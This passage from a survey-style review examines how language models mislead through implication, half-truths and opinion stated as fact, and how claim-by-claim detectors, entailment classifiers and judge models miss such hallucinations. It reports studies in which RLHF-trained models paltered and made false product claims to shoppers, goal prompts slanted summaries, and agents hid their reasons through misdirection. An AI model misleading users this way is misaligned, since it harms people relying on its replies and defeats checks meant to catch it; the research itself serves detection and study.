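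In dialogue, the false presupposition often comes from the user. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, give the example of Peter asking Mary how old the king of France is. If Mary answers "65", Peter will conclude that she also believes France has a king. Linguists use the term "accommodation" for accepting a premise in this way. It usually keeps conversation moving, but here it confirms a mistake. At Harbor, a user might ask how long the wait for knee surgery is. The reply "The records list no waiting time" is true, but it leaves the user believing that knee surgery is available there.

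Lachenmaier and colleagues tested three models on German politics, using four parties' positions on 38 claims from an official voting-advice tool for the 2024 European elections. For each position they wrote direct questions, such as whether it is true that the far-right AfD favours permanent border controls within the EU. They also wrote loaded questions with a false premise, such as whether voters resented the fact that the AfD does not favour such controls. Each model answered 882 loaded questions three times, and seven annotators judged whether it accepted or rejected the premise. If a model said it did not know, that counted as rejection.

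| Model | Accepted the false premise | Imprecise answer | Rejected it | Correct on direct questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.4% | 20.5% | 38.1% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 20.7% | 51.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.1% | 25.5% | 10.4% | 61.6% |

Lack of knowledge explains some of these failures. The direct questions had yes-or-no answers, so Llama-3-8B's 51.4% is about what guessing would achieve. But GPT-4o often accepted false premises that it had the knowledge to correct. Even when it had answered all six matching direct questions correctly, it rejected the loaded question's false premise on all three attempts in only 52.7% of cases.

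Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that the models may have picked up the human habit of avoiding open disagreement. GPT-4o correctly answered 89.5% of direct questions when the answer was yes and 63.6% when it was no. This gap is consistent with their explanation, but also with a simple bias towards "yes". They did not analyse answers to loaded questions with true premises, so a model that rejected every premise would have scored perfectly. The models date from 2024, and the party positions may be newer than their training data. That could explain why a model failed to give the correct position, but accepting a false one would still be an error, because the model could have answered that it didn't know.

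### Half-truths

A half-truth is a true statement that misleads because it leaves out relevant information. Reboul gives an example from a court hearing. A witness had just denied having any Swiss bank accounts, and a lawyer asked whether he had ever had one. The witness replied that "the company" had once had an account in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but the witness had also held a personal account. Reboul contrasts this answer with a false statement by Jérôme Cahuzac, the French budget minister, who told parliament in 2012 that he had never had a foreign account when he had several.

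The witness's answer also works by implicature. The lawyer would expect the witness to mention a personal account if there had been one, and so would infer that there was none. Implicature is the inference the listener draws from what a half-truth omits. Every reply leaves something out, so an omission is a fault only if the missing fact is material, meaning that it could plausibly change what the listener decides.

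Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied whether training can make models mislead people with true statements, which they call "paltering". They examined reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for replies that people rate highly. In their main test, the model plays a shop assistant, and the customer sees only the prices of three products. The assistant also has a list of eight features for each product, some of them marked as not specified.

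In one example, the customer wants the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, a fine filter that helps people with allergies. Option C has one and costs $302. Option B costs $268, and its filter type is not specified. Before RLHF, Llama-3-8B correctly recommended C. After RLHF, it recommended B as the cheapest option that "may meet your requirement". This is literally true, since nothing in the list rules it out. But the reply doesn't reveal that B's filter is unknown or that C certainly has the right one. (It also calls B popular with customers, for which the assistant had no evidence.)

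Liang and colleagues used another model, o3-mini, to label replies for paltering and three other faults. After RLHF, paltering rose by 57.8% (apparently percentage points) in the shop test, and the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction rating also rose. Paltering rose much less elsewhere, by 7.9% on a set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant and by 4.1% on political questions. The effect may have been so large in the shop test partly because the trained models and the shop scenarios came from the same earlier project.

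False statements increased along with paltering after RLHF. When a product lacked the feature that the customer wanted, Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had it in 11.8% of cases before RLHF and 67.9% afterwards. A detector of asserted falsehoods could therefore find many in these replies, but it would miss some of what harmed the customer. Liang and colleagues also estimated how much worse customers' choices were when a reply contained each fault, holding the other faults constant. After RLHF, the estimated loss from paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while the loss from unverified claims changed little, from 0.58 to 0.53. These estimates are statistical associations, and paltering may be more common in situations where customers would choose badly anyway.

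A model's instructions can also affect paltering. Paltering by GPT-4o-mini rose by 11.5% when Liang and colleagues told it to reason before answering, and by 9.7% when they told it to serve a company's interests as well as the user's.

### The same facts with a different goal

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) examines the effect of a goal more closely. It uses 160 scenarios in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law. In each, someone faces a decision, and the model receives three facts in favour of an option and three against. The model writes one summary under a neutral instruction and another in a role with a goal, such as that of an enrolment specialist whose program wants more families to join an insurance plan. The second instruction gives the goal but does not tell the model to hide anything.

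The 12 models that Giannouris and colleagues tested left out very little. Neutral summaries included 99.6% of the unfavourable facts, and goal-driven summaries included 98.5%. The goal had more effect on order and wording. The researchers compared every favourable fact with every unfavourable one and recorded which came first. With a goal, the favourable fact came first more often, by about 11 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for 11 of the 12 models. A judge model also scored the wording of each fact as 1 if it favoured the goal, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it worked against it. With a goal, the average score rose by 0.20, and the rise was significant for every model.

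In one pair of summaries, the neutral version gives the insurance plan's annual out-of-pocket maximum as $8,900, and the goal-driven version gives it as "just $8,900". The plan covers out-of-network care only in listed emergencies, and the goal-driven version presents this restriction as an "emergency safety net". A checker that only tests whether each of the six facts appears would pass both versions. The word "just" comes close to an opinion stated as fact, because it suggests that $8,900 is a small sum, and whether it is depends on the family.

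The low rate of omission may not carry over to ordinary use. The models had six short facts to summarise and little reason to drop any. An assistant that answers one question from a long medical record must leave out most of it, so it has far more opportunity to omit something important.

Slanted wording doesn't always mislead. Giannouris and colleagues showed two annotators all six facts and both summaries for the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores and the 25 with the lowest. They asked which summary, if either, gave a more favourable impression than the evidence warranted. The annotators chose the goal-driven summary in 28 of 50 judgements on the high-scoring pairs and in 7 of 50 on the low-scoring ones. The scores therefore track something readers notice, but in the other 22 judgements on the high-scoring pairs, the annotators did not choose the goal-driven summary.

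Giannouris and colleagues reduced the shift in wording in two small models by adding a short instruction to cover all the facts and not to soften or amplify any of them. The shift fell from 0.18 to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.23 to 0.09 for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Intent and effect

Liang and colleagues define paltering as the use of true statements "intended to mislead". If hallucination by implication required intent to mislead, the Harbor reply might not qualify, since the assistant may have aimed only to answer the question.

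Reboul takes two distinctions between lying and misleading from a 2012 book by the philosopher Jennifer Saul. Lying must be deliberate, but a speaker can mislead by accident. A lie is also still a lie if nobody believes it, whereas a speaker misleads someone only if that person ends up with a false belief. By this account, a system without intentions could mislead but not lie.

Hallucination doesn't ordinarily require intent. Researchers call a model's wrong date a hallucination without asking whether the model meant to deceive anyone, so it would be strange to require intent only when the falsehood is implied.

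Liang and colleagues have a reply to the worry that machines have no intentions. They look at which outcomes a system prioritises, which they call its effective intent, and at how it internally represents reality, its effective belief. They also propose a "Bullshit Index" to measure how far a model's claims depend on its beliefs:

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model assigns to a statement when asked directly, *y* is 1 if the model claims the statement is true and 0 if it claims the statement is false, and *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y* over many statements. An index near 1 means that the model's claims are almost unrelated to its beliefs, as measured by *p*. An index near 0 means that they are closely linked, either because the model claims what it believes or because it systematically claims the opposite. In the shop test, the index rose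 by about 0.29 after RLHF.

This is useful evidence that the training made the model less committed to reporting what it had represented as true. But the index covers explicit claims. The Harbor assistant explicitly claims there were no deaths, and a model with access to the records should assign that claim a high probability, so the sentence would look sincere on this index.

A definition by intent would also separate cases that are identical for the user. One assistant might mention the lack of deaths because its operator wants more patients at Harbor, and another because it found a zero in a database. The difference matters to whoever has to fix the assistant or assign blame. But a patient choosing a surgeon needs the same correction in both cases, and a detector that sees only the reply and the records usually can't distinguish them.

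Giannouris and colleagues make no inference about a model's beliefs or intent. They asked annotators what a "reasonable recipient" would be more likely to do after reading each summary. Saul's use of "mislead" requires that someone was actually misled, but a detector has to classify a reply before anyone knows whether a particular user was. It therefore needs a similar standard, based on what a reasonable listener would conclude. Under such a definition, the Harbor reply contains a hallucination regardless of what produced it.

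### When listeners disagree

Listeners can draw different conclusions from the same remark, which is a problem for any definition that depends on the listener. Grice's remark about prison could suggest that the friend is dishonest or that the friend's colleagues are treacherous, and Grice does not choose between them. Under such a definition, readers who draw different conclusions from a reply might disagree about whether it conveys a falsehood.

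Liang and colleagues recruited 1,200 people to judge replies from 30 scenarios, with ten people deciding whether each reply contained a given fault. The participants often disagreed, and their agreement on paltering was only 0.11, not far above chance. The judge model matched the majority verdict on paltering in 70% of cases. In a second study, people who had read the judge's reasoning agreed with it 92% of the time, but the researchers acknowledge that reading it probably influenced them.

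The low agreement is weaker evidence for the objection than it looks. Participants in the first study had to judge whether a reply left out something important, but they saw only the user's question and the reply, not the background information the assistant had received. They also had to apply an unfamiliar label. Two people may disagree about whether the Harbor reply is "paltering" and still give the same answer to "Does Harbor do knee surgery?"

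Differences in listeners' prior beliefs may matter less than the objection assumes. With the earlier illustrative numbers, a listener who initially assigns a probability of 0.2 to Harbor doing knee surgery ends at 0.88, and one who starts at 0.8 ends at 0.99. Both will probably book an appointment. How listeners see the speaker matters more. Someone who thinks the assistant recites database fields regardless of the question will learn little from "no deaths".

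The definition therefore has to specify a listener who asked this question, has not seen the records and assumes the assistant is being cooperative. Most such listeners would probably conclude that Harbor operates on knees. When even these listeners draw different conclusions, as they might from the remark about prison, there is no single false conclusion for a detector to flag. Annotators can record the difference between these cases by reporting what share of listeners drew the false conclusion, rather than a yes or no.

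## Detectors that check a reply claim by claim

Longer replies usually mix supported and unsupported statements, so a single verdict on the whole reply says little about what is wrong with it. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) proposed checking each statement separately. They asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people, split each biography into short statements and compared these with Wikipedia. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences contained both supported and unsupported information. Researchers have since adapted the method to dialogue, where it can locate an asserted falsehood precisely but often drops opinions and implications before scoring.

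### From reply to score

Some systems merge or skip steps, but a full pipeline would process the Harbor reply like this:

1. Split the reply into short claims. Here there are three: the address, the ranking and the absence of deaths.
2. Make each claim understandable on its own. "It" becomes "Harbor Clinic", and "last year" becomes a date.
3. Decide which claims evidence could settle, and set the others aside.
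4. Retrieve evidence for each remaining claim. For Harbor this means the clinic's records, but many systems use Wikipedia or a web search.
5. Label each claim as supported, contradicted or neither.
6. Combine the labels into a score.

The usual score is the number of supported claims divided by the number of checked claims. Min and colleagues write it as

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbf{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

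where $A_y$ is the list of claims in reply *y* and *C* is the source. A model's FActScore is the average of *f* over all the prompts it answers, leaving out those it declines. Human checkers gave InstructGPT 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%.

Min and colleagues say the formula assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. They chose biographies partly because these contain few debatable statements. Even so, five of the 30 unsupported PerplexityAI claims they examined (16.7%) were subjective. In one, PerplexityAI wrote that an actor's achievements would "surely prove to be as heroic" as those of his characters. Wikipedia attributes this view to a journalist at *The Guardian*, but PerplexityAI copied the words without the attribution. The original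 FActScore has no step for setting opinions aside, so it penalised this opinion stated as fact.

### How opinions drop out

In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected that the earlier FActScore assumes evidence could prove or disprove every claim, which is wrong for most kinds of writing. Their system, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims. *VeriFastScore* (2025), which describes a faster version, defines these as claims about a single event or state that a reliable outside source could confirm. According to *DecMetrics* (2025), a detector that treats examples and hypotheticals as factual claims may also penalise a model unfairly.

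The effect on opinions is clearest in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025). A language model in their system, Claimify, rewrites each sentence to keep only its verifiable content. Their guidelines for human annotators apply a similar standard. One example describes John, the CEO of Company X, as "a notable example of strong leadership", and the only claim to check is that John is the CEO. The guidelines also class "Leveraging AI is essential for maximizing productivity" as an opinion, although nothing in its wording marks it as one.

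Claimify could discard "It is the leading clinic for knees" before the detector checks the records for a ranking. It would remove the sentence as unverifiable if the model classifies "leading" as praise, or as ambiguous if the model can't determine whether "leading" means best or busiest.

Some extractors don't remove opinions. Metropolitansky and Larson compared several extractors on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, running each extractor with GPT-4o. Human annotators had judged that 63% of the sentences in the comparison contained a factual claim.

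| Extractor | Took a claim from sentences that had one | Took nothing from sentences that had none |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 93.9% | 88.3% |
| VeriScore | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| SAFE | 99.5% | 6.5% |
| DnD | 99.6% | 2.7% |

SAFE and DnD have no instructions for sentences without factual claims, so they extract something from nearly all of them. Opinions then reach the labelling step, where they will usually lack support. VeriScore removes almost all such sentences, but it also loses about a third of the factual ones. Claimify has the best balance, though the comparison may favour it, since one of its creators was an annotator and settled most of the disagreements. The differences are still large enough that the choice of extractor affects how the detector treats opinions.

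### Why the implied claim is missing

Extractors miss implied falsehoods for a different reason. Metropolitansky and Larson require that the reply entail each extracted claim, meaning the claim must be true if the reply is true. This rule stops an extractor from inventing claims that are then counted against the model. When they had GPT-4o check for entailment, 99.0% of Claimify's claims and 99.2% of VeriScore's passed.

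An implicature normally fails this test. It can be true that Harbor had no deaths from knee surgery and false that it operates on knees. An extractor that listed "Harbor operates on knees" would therefore make an error by this standard, even though it had found the false belief the user is likely to form.

Adding context so that each claim can be understood on its own can prevent errors, but it doesn't reveal what a claim implies. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, John Smith expresses support for government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles. A detector that checks only "John Smith supports government regulations" might find that he opposes regulating AI and wrongly reject the claim. Claimify can add such context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". But adding context to Harbor's sentence about deaths leaves the sentence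 true and its implication unstated.

Better retrieval wouldn't necessarily help either. Suppose the detector retrieves the full record for knee surgery, which lists zero operations beside zero deaths. The labelling step checks only whether this evidence supports the claim about deaths. It does, so the claim passes, even though the same record contains the fact that would correct the user.

### Two scores for the same reply

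The Harbor reply scores 100% (2 out of 2) if the detector drops the opinion and 67% (2 out of 3) if it counts the opinion as unsupported. The table compares this reply with two invented alternatives.

| Reply | Opinion dropped | Opinion counted as unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Address, "the leading clinic for knees", no deaths | 2/2 = 100% | 2/3 = 67% |
| Address, "I like the staff", no deaths | 2/2 = 100% | 2/3 = 67% |
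| Address, no knee operations last year | 2/2 = 100% | 2/2 = 100% |

Dropping opinions gives all three replies a perfect score, including the only one with the information the user needs. Counting opinions as unsupported lowers the score of the reply with the baseless claim about the leading clinic, but it lowers the score of the harmless "I like the staff" by the same amount. Neither policy penalises the sentence about deaths, which counts as a supported claim in both columns.

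Researchers still use both policies. *It's All Training* (2026) divides the number of supported facts by the total number of facts in a reply, including those its judge model labels "Inconclusive". *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore, which leaves out unverifiable content.

An average can also hide a bad claim among good ones. If the Harbor assistant added the clinic's correct phone number and opening hours, its score with the opinion counted would rise from 67% to 80% (4 out of 5), but the user would learn nothing more about knee surgery. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found a similar problem in models trained to be more factual. One training method rewarded any supported claim, even an irrelevant one, and 36% of the resulting model's biographies contained irrelevant claims. When the researchers removed irrelevant claims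 from the scoring, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for all the methods that produced long answers. However, a relevance filter would probably keep the sentence about deaths at Harbor, because it appears to answer the question.

VeriScore also measures how much a reply says. Its precision is the share of supported claims, as above. If a reply has *S* supported claims, and *K* is the number expected of a good reply, its recall is

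$$R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right)$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With the opinion dropped and *K* set at 4, the Harbor reply has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. The formula lowers the score because the reply has too few supported claims, regardless of what they are about. Adding the phone number and opening hours would raise the score to 1. Adding the fact that Harbor did no knee operations would raise it no more than adding either of those details.

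A reply that contains only opinions needs a special rule, because the detector drops opinions and the score becomes zero divided by zero. Amatya and colleagues give such replies a precision of zero. Under that rule, "It is the leading clinic for knees" scores 0% by itself and 100% if the assistant adds the correct street address.

### Early datasets for dialogue

Conversation contains so much opinion that researchers soon made it a separate task to decide whether a reply can be checked. DialFact, a 2021 dataset from Gupta and colleagues, has 22,245 replies, some written by people and some by machines. A detector must first decide whether a reply contains verifiable information, then find evidence in Wikipedia, and finally label the reply as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Replies with nothing verifiable, such as personal opinions, automatically get the "not enough information"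 label.

The simple methods of the time did poorly on the first task. The best one combined word overlap with an entailment classifier and was right 82.8% of the time. Labeling every reply verifiable would have been right about 88% of the time, because only 1,389 of the 11,809 test replies were non-verifiable. The best method's F1 on those replies was only 39.1%.

DialFact also labels each reply as a whole, so an opinion can be marked as supported because it appears alongside a supported fact. In one example, a speaker mentions listening to Them Crooked Vultures, another of the musician Dave Grohl's groups, and adds, "It was not one of his best groups." The evidence confirms only that Grohl co-founded the group and plays drums in it, but the human label for the whole reply is "supported".

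Kamei, Shiono and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Response Generation Not Requiring Factual Judgment*, concentrated on the exemption itself. They argue that feelings and opinions make conversation more engaging, so a system should identify sentences that need no fact check and remove them before looking for hallucinations. Their dataset, DDFC, contains 1,317 sentences from conversations based on Wikipedia. Crowd workers sorted them by answering up to three questions:

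1. Does the sentence only express agreement, disagreement or feedback? If so, exempt it.
2. Does it provide new information? If not, exempt it.
3. Is everything in it based on the speaker's opinions, experiences, thoughts or feelings? If so, exempt it. Otherwise, check it.

About 60% of the sentences were exempt. The best model, a version of Llama 2 trained on 1,000 of the sentences, correctly classified 88.3% of the other 317. Without that training, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 exempted most sentences and were right 58% to 59% of the time, about as often as a program that exempted everything. These models are old and newer ones may do better, but the result is a reason to be cautious about simply asking a model which sentences need checking.

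Even after training, about one in twelve of the sentences that the best model exempted did need a check. For example, it exempted "That means a bigger crowd", a short, casual sentence that makes a factual prediction or inference. People applying the questions could also disagree about Harbor. Someone who reads "the leading clinic" as the speaker's opinion would exempt it at the third question, while someone who reads it as a ranking would send it for checking.

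### One label for opinions and missing evidence

In *FineDialFact*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the splitting step to dialogue. They had several language models continue conversations from two existing collections, mixed these replies with the original ones, and used a Llama model to split all the replies into short claims. Annotators then compared 1,000 claims with Wikipedia and the earlier conversation, and found that the evidence supported 381, refuted 97 and was insufficient for 522.

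The models' instructions exclude both kinds of non-factual hallucination. The splitting prompt limits the model to the given information and forbids "making inferences", which rules out implicatures. The checking prompt has the model label opinions, questions and unclear assertions "not enough information". An opinion therefore gets the same label as a factual claim that Wikipedia doesn't cover.

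GPT-4o did best when it received worked examples and reasoned step by step. Its F1 was 0.86 on claims from OpenDialKG, which contains recommendations and casual conversation. HybriDialogue, a collection of conversations in which people look for information, was harder. The best F1 on it was 0.74, according to the 2026 version of the paper (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026).

Checking only the literal words can also cause false alarms. One reply gives the capacity of the Stade de France as 80,000, while the evidence gives 80,698. The dataset labels this "refuted", so when Qwen3-32B accepted the figure as a reasonable approximation in one test, it was marked wrong. Most people who asked about the stadium's size would probably take 80,000 as a round number and come away with a roughly accurate belief.

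### VISTA's separate labels

In VISTA, Lewis and colleagues separate opinions from factual claims that lack evidence. When their system cannot verify a claim, it gives the claim one of four labels:

| Label | Meaning | Possible example at Harbor |
|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | Opinion, advice, personal experience or conversational remark | I like the staff. |
| Contradicted | The reference text or earlier verified facts conflict with it | Harbor did 200 knee operations last year. |
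| Lacking evidence | A factual claim that the sources neither confirm nor deny | Harbor has free parking. |
| Abstention | An expression of uncertainty or a refusal to answer | I don't know how long the wait is. |

VISTA also adds verified and out-of-scope claims to a store of background knowledge, which it can use as evidence when it checks later turns.

Lewis and colleagues compared VISTA with FActScore and with a judge model that gave a direct verdict on each reply. They ran all three methods on eight language models and four dialogue benchmarks. VISTA was more accurate than FActScore in all 32 combinations of model and benchmark, and more accurate than the judge in 30. The table gives the percentage of turns that each method classified correctly with GPT-5, one of the strongest models in the test, and Mistral-7B, one of the smallest.

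| Benchmark | GPT-5: VISTA | FActScore | Judge | Mistral-7B: VISTA | FActScore | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIS | 60.2 | 59.2 | 57.4 | 58.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 |
| BEGIN | 87.2 | 71.0 | 70.0 | 72.0 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| FaithDial | 79.5 | 67.0 | 64.7 | 72.0 | 48.4 | 46.4 |
| FADE | 63.4 | 59.9 | 59.5 | 66.0 | 45.9 | 41.6 |

The four labels don't explain these gains, because the benchmarks count anything the source doesn't support as a hallucination. To match this, Lewis and colleagues counted a turn as unverifiable if it contained any claim that was not verified, so "I like the staff" still counts against a reply. In tests with DeepSeek-V3 on FaithDial, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 77.2% without the earlier conversation and to 70.2% without worked examples in the prompts, which suggests that both contributed to the gains. Removing the stored background knowledge from the checking step made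 no difference.

A better test of the labels uses 888 claims that human annotators sorted into the same categories. GPT-5 chose the annotators' label for 81.5% of them, compared with 47.1% for a program that always answers "verified". The annotators' work also shows that older benchmarks treated opinions inconsistently. Their verdicts differed from the original ones in 26.4% of turns, usually because they found something unverifiable in a turn that the benchmark had passed. In 18 of these 52 newly unverifiable turns, the unverifiable content was subjective or uncertain. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that splitting the replies into claims may have made the annotators look more closely.

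The out-of-scope label still covers too much. It would probably apply to "the leading clinic for knees" as well as to "I like the staff", since its definition doesn't depend on how the speaker words an opinion. VISTA's prompt includes a worked example that labels as out of scope, because it is a personal preference, the claim that most people prefer front-loading washing machines because they look more modern. But what most people prefer, and why, is a factual question that a survey could investigate. A model that follows this example may not check appeals to an unnamed majority, which are a common way of stating an opinion as fact.

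The store of background knowledge could make this worse, because it allows an assistant's own opinion to be used as evidence for itself. Suppose the assistant calls Harbor "the leading clinic" in one turn and repeats it later. VISTA may label the first statement out of scope and store it, then find the stored copy and mark the second statement as verified. Lewis and colleagues don't report such a case, and the store had little effect on FaithDial.

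VISTA handles unstated content better than most extractors. It prompts a model to extract ideas that the speaker has "stated or implied", and the model must include presuppositions. From "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique", it should extract the claim that embroidery is a needlework technique, and from "Harbor's knee surgeon is available on Fridays", the claim that Harbor has a knee surgeon, which the detector can then look up. But the prompt's worked examples cover only presuppositions and facts from the setting, such as where a conversation takes place. None shows a true remark that suggests a false conclusion, so the word "implied" alone may not lead a model to extract one. Some newer detectors deliberately add such conclusions to the list of claims to check.

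Splitting a reply into claims can also make detection worse. In the test on contradictions between turns, all six models had a higher F1 when they judged the conversation directly than when they followed VISTA's standard steps. GPT-5 reached 89.1% by judging directly, but missed most of the contradictions when it used VISTA's steps. The researchers now offer a direct check of the whole turn as an optional extra step.

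### Exempting emotional support

Some detectors are designed to exempt parts of a reply from checking. The detector in *TEA-Bench*, a benchmark for emotional-support assistants, is meant to find factual errors without penalising the assistant's style or empathy. The benchmark distinguishes emotional support, which an assistant can give through sympathetic language alone, from practical help, which depends on facts about the user's situation. The assistants can use 31 tools, including maps, weather reports and online forums.

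The detector is a language model that checks only the assistant's latest reply. It first looks for facts or advice that depend on the outside world, such as a named place, an event or the weather. It then splits these into small units and tries to trace each one to something the user said or a tool returned. It exempts sympathy and generic suggestions such as keeping a journal or listening to music. If an assistant recommends a particular café that appears in neither the conversation nor the tool results, the detector should flag it.

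Three people labelled 150 replies in total to test the detector. When the detector reported a hallucination, they agreed 89% of the time, and the published F1 implies that it found about 76% of the hallucinations they identified. But the labellers followed the same instructions as the detector, so the test measured how well it applies the exemption, not whether the exemption is wise.

The exemption also keeps sympathy and generic advice from lowering the benchmark's hallucination rate, which is the share of factual content that is hallucinated. Without tools, the small model Qwen3-8B had a rate of 11%, compared with 71% for the much larger Qwen3-235B. The small model also made factual statements in fewer of its replies, 52% compared with 79%. An assistant that rarely offers specific help could therefore have a low rate, so the benchmark also reports the amount of factual content.

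The riskiest part of the exemption covers details that the detector treats as common sense. Once a tool has returned a real park, the assistant may say that it is quiet or has trees. If the park turns out to be noisy, a stressed user has wasted a walk. The instructions don't specify whether the assistant may also call a real clinic "leading", which could influence someone's choice of surgeon.

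## Classifiers and judge models that rate a whole reply

A detector can also give one verdict on a whole reply. This takes less computation than checking each claim, and it considers the sentences together, as the user does. Entailment classifiers compare the reply with a source, while judge models apply a written definition of hallucination. Both can flag "It is the leading clinic for knees", depending on how they are set up, but with their usual settings both pass the sentence about deaths.

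### What an entailment classifier decides

An entailment classifier takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels how the second relates to the first. *Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definitions. The hypothesis follows from the premise if it is definitely correct given the premise, contradicts the premise if it is definitely incorrect, and is neutral otherwise. To detect hallucinations, researchers use the source as the premise and the reply as the hypothesis.

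Given the Harbor records, the classifier should label the address and the sentence about deaths "entailed" and the ranking "neutral". If it takes all three sentences as a single hypothesis, it should return "neutral", which doesn't show which part of the reply goes beyond the records.

The classifier could reject "Harbor operates on knees" if it received that sentence as a hypothesis, but the sentence isn't in the reply. Reversing the texts so that the reply is the premise doesn't help under the standard definitions, because the reply's words don't entail the implicature and the label is still neutral.

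### How "neither" becomes a label

A classifier usually returns three probabilities that add up to 1: $p_e$ that the hypothesis follows, $p_n$ that it is neutral and $p_c$ that it contradicts the premise. Someone has to turn these into a hallucination score. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of detectors, includes one that uses only the probability of contradiction, though its evidence is a set of other answers from the same model and not a source document. *HalluScan* (2026) uses the probability that a claim does not follow. For a single sentence, the two scores are

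$$s_1 = p_c \qquad s_2 = 1 - p_e = p_n + p_c$$

The table applies both to the Harbor reply, with the records as evidence and invented probabilities.

| Sentence | Follows | Neutral | Contradicts | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is on Mill Street. | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| It is the leading clinic for knees. | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| It had no deaths from knee surgery last year. | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

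The first score passes the opinion and the second flags it, although both use the same probabilities from the same classifier. Both scores pass the sentence about deaths.

The rule for combining scores also matters. The *OpenHalDet* detector takes the highest sentence score, which here is 0.05. *HalluScan* splits the reply into claims and averages their scores, which gives 0.33. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the reply would pass under both rules, even though *HalluScan* gave the opinion a score of 0.95.

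### Training a classifier on implied meaning

Havaldar and colleagues propose that classifiers count implied conclusions as following from a text, but label them separately from explicit ones. In one example, a colleague asks Alicia whether she wants to hang out later, and she answers, "I could do with a stiff drink." The explicit conclusion is that she could do with a drink, and the implied one is that she hopes to spend time with her colleague. Their dataset, INLI, has 10,000 short texts, each with an explicit, an implied, a neutral and a contradictory hypothesis.

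They trained the same model, T5-XXL, on each of four standard datasets and then tested it on the conclusions in INLI that do follow.

| Training data | Implied conclusions recognised | Explicit conclusions recognised |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 50.0% | 94.3% |
| MNLI | 52.8% | 96.5% |
| WANLI | 52.5% | 90.5% |
| ANLI | 71.4% | 98.3% |

The errors in this table are all failures to recognise a valid conclusion, and they probably reflect the training data. Havaldar and colleagues estimate that about 16% of the valid conclusions in ANLI are implied, compared with 4% to 9% in the other three datasets. Classifiers can learn to recognise implied conclusions, as models trained on INLI did. *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (2020) had earlier found that the language model BERT could make some inferences of this kind very well after seeing few explicit examples.

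However, a classifier that recognises implications can still miss implied falsehoods. The records are usually the premise, so a classifier that accepts implications will accept more claims as supported and may miss more hallucinations. To catch an implied falsehood, it would have to run twice, first to confirm that the reply implies "Harbor operates on knees" and then to check that sentence against the records. Another component would have to propose that sentence beforehand.

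### The definition in the prompt

A judge model is more flexible than a classifier because its instructions are written in ordinary language. It could be told to identify what a patient would wrongly conclude from the Harbor reply. Most prompts set a narrower task, and some explicitly exclude opinion stated as fact and falsehood by implication.

One prompt that Valjakka and colleagues tested includes the rule "Wrong-but-vague is NOT a hallucination". A judge that follows this rule should pass "the leading clinic for knees", because the phrase is vague. The judge prompt in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), which is for finding deception, excludes replies that merely argue for a position or use confident language, as well as unsupported inferences without evidence of deliberate misleading. These exclusions are sensible for a study of deception, but a judge with this prompt would pass most opinions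 stated as fact.

The definition in *Trilemma* (2026) comes much closer to implied falsehood. The paper studies AI agents that may hide their real reason for preferring one task over another, which is to avoid a colleague called Bob. A judge labels a substitute reason "misdirection" if it is "built from true material and gets its force from selection or emphasis". A second judge then reads the agent's private reasoning. If the agent doesn't acknowledge the misdirection there, the final label is "no deception". A similar rule would clear an assistant that had simply restated a zero from Harbor's database.

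### Testing judges on five types of hallucination

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges on 9,852 test items from six datasets. Five were decision models, which choose between fixed labels and give a probability for each instead of writing text. The sixth was GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model that cost 10 to 200 times as much to run. Each judge received the reply, the user's instruction where there was one, and a prompt that defined a single type of hallucination. For context inconsistency, it also received the source.

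The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated replies that a judge flags and the share of clean replies that it passes. A judge that flags every reply, or none, scores 50%.

| Type | What the judge looks for | Best decision model | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | Claims that conflict with known facts | 78.9% | 81.6% |
| Factual fabrication | Invented or unverifiable claims, and overclaims | 82.7% | 82.1% |
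| Context inconsistency | Claims that the source contradicts or doesn't support | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Logical inconsistency | Contradictions within the reply | 73.3% | 77.1% |
| Instruction inconsistency | Failures to follow the user's instructions | 71.1% | 78.9% |

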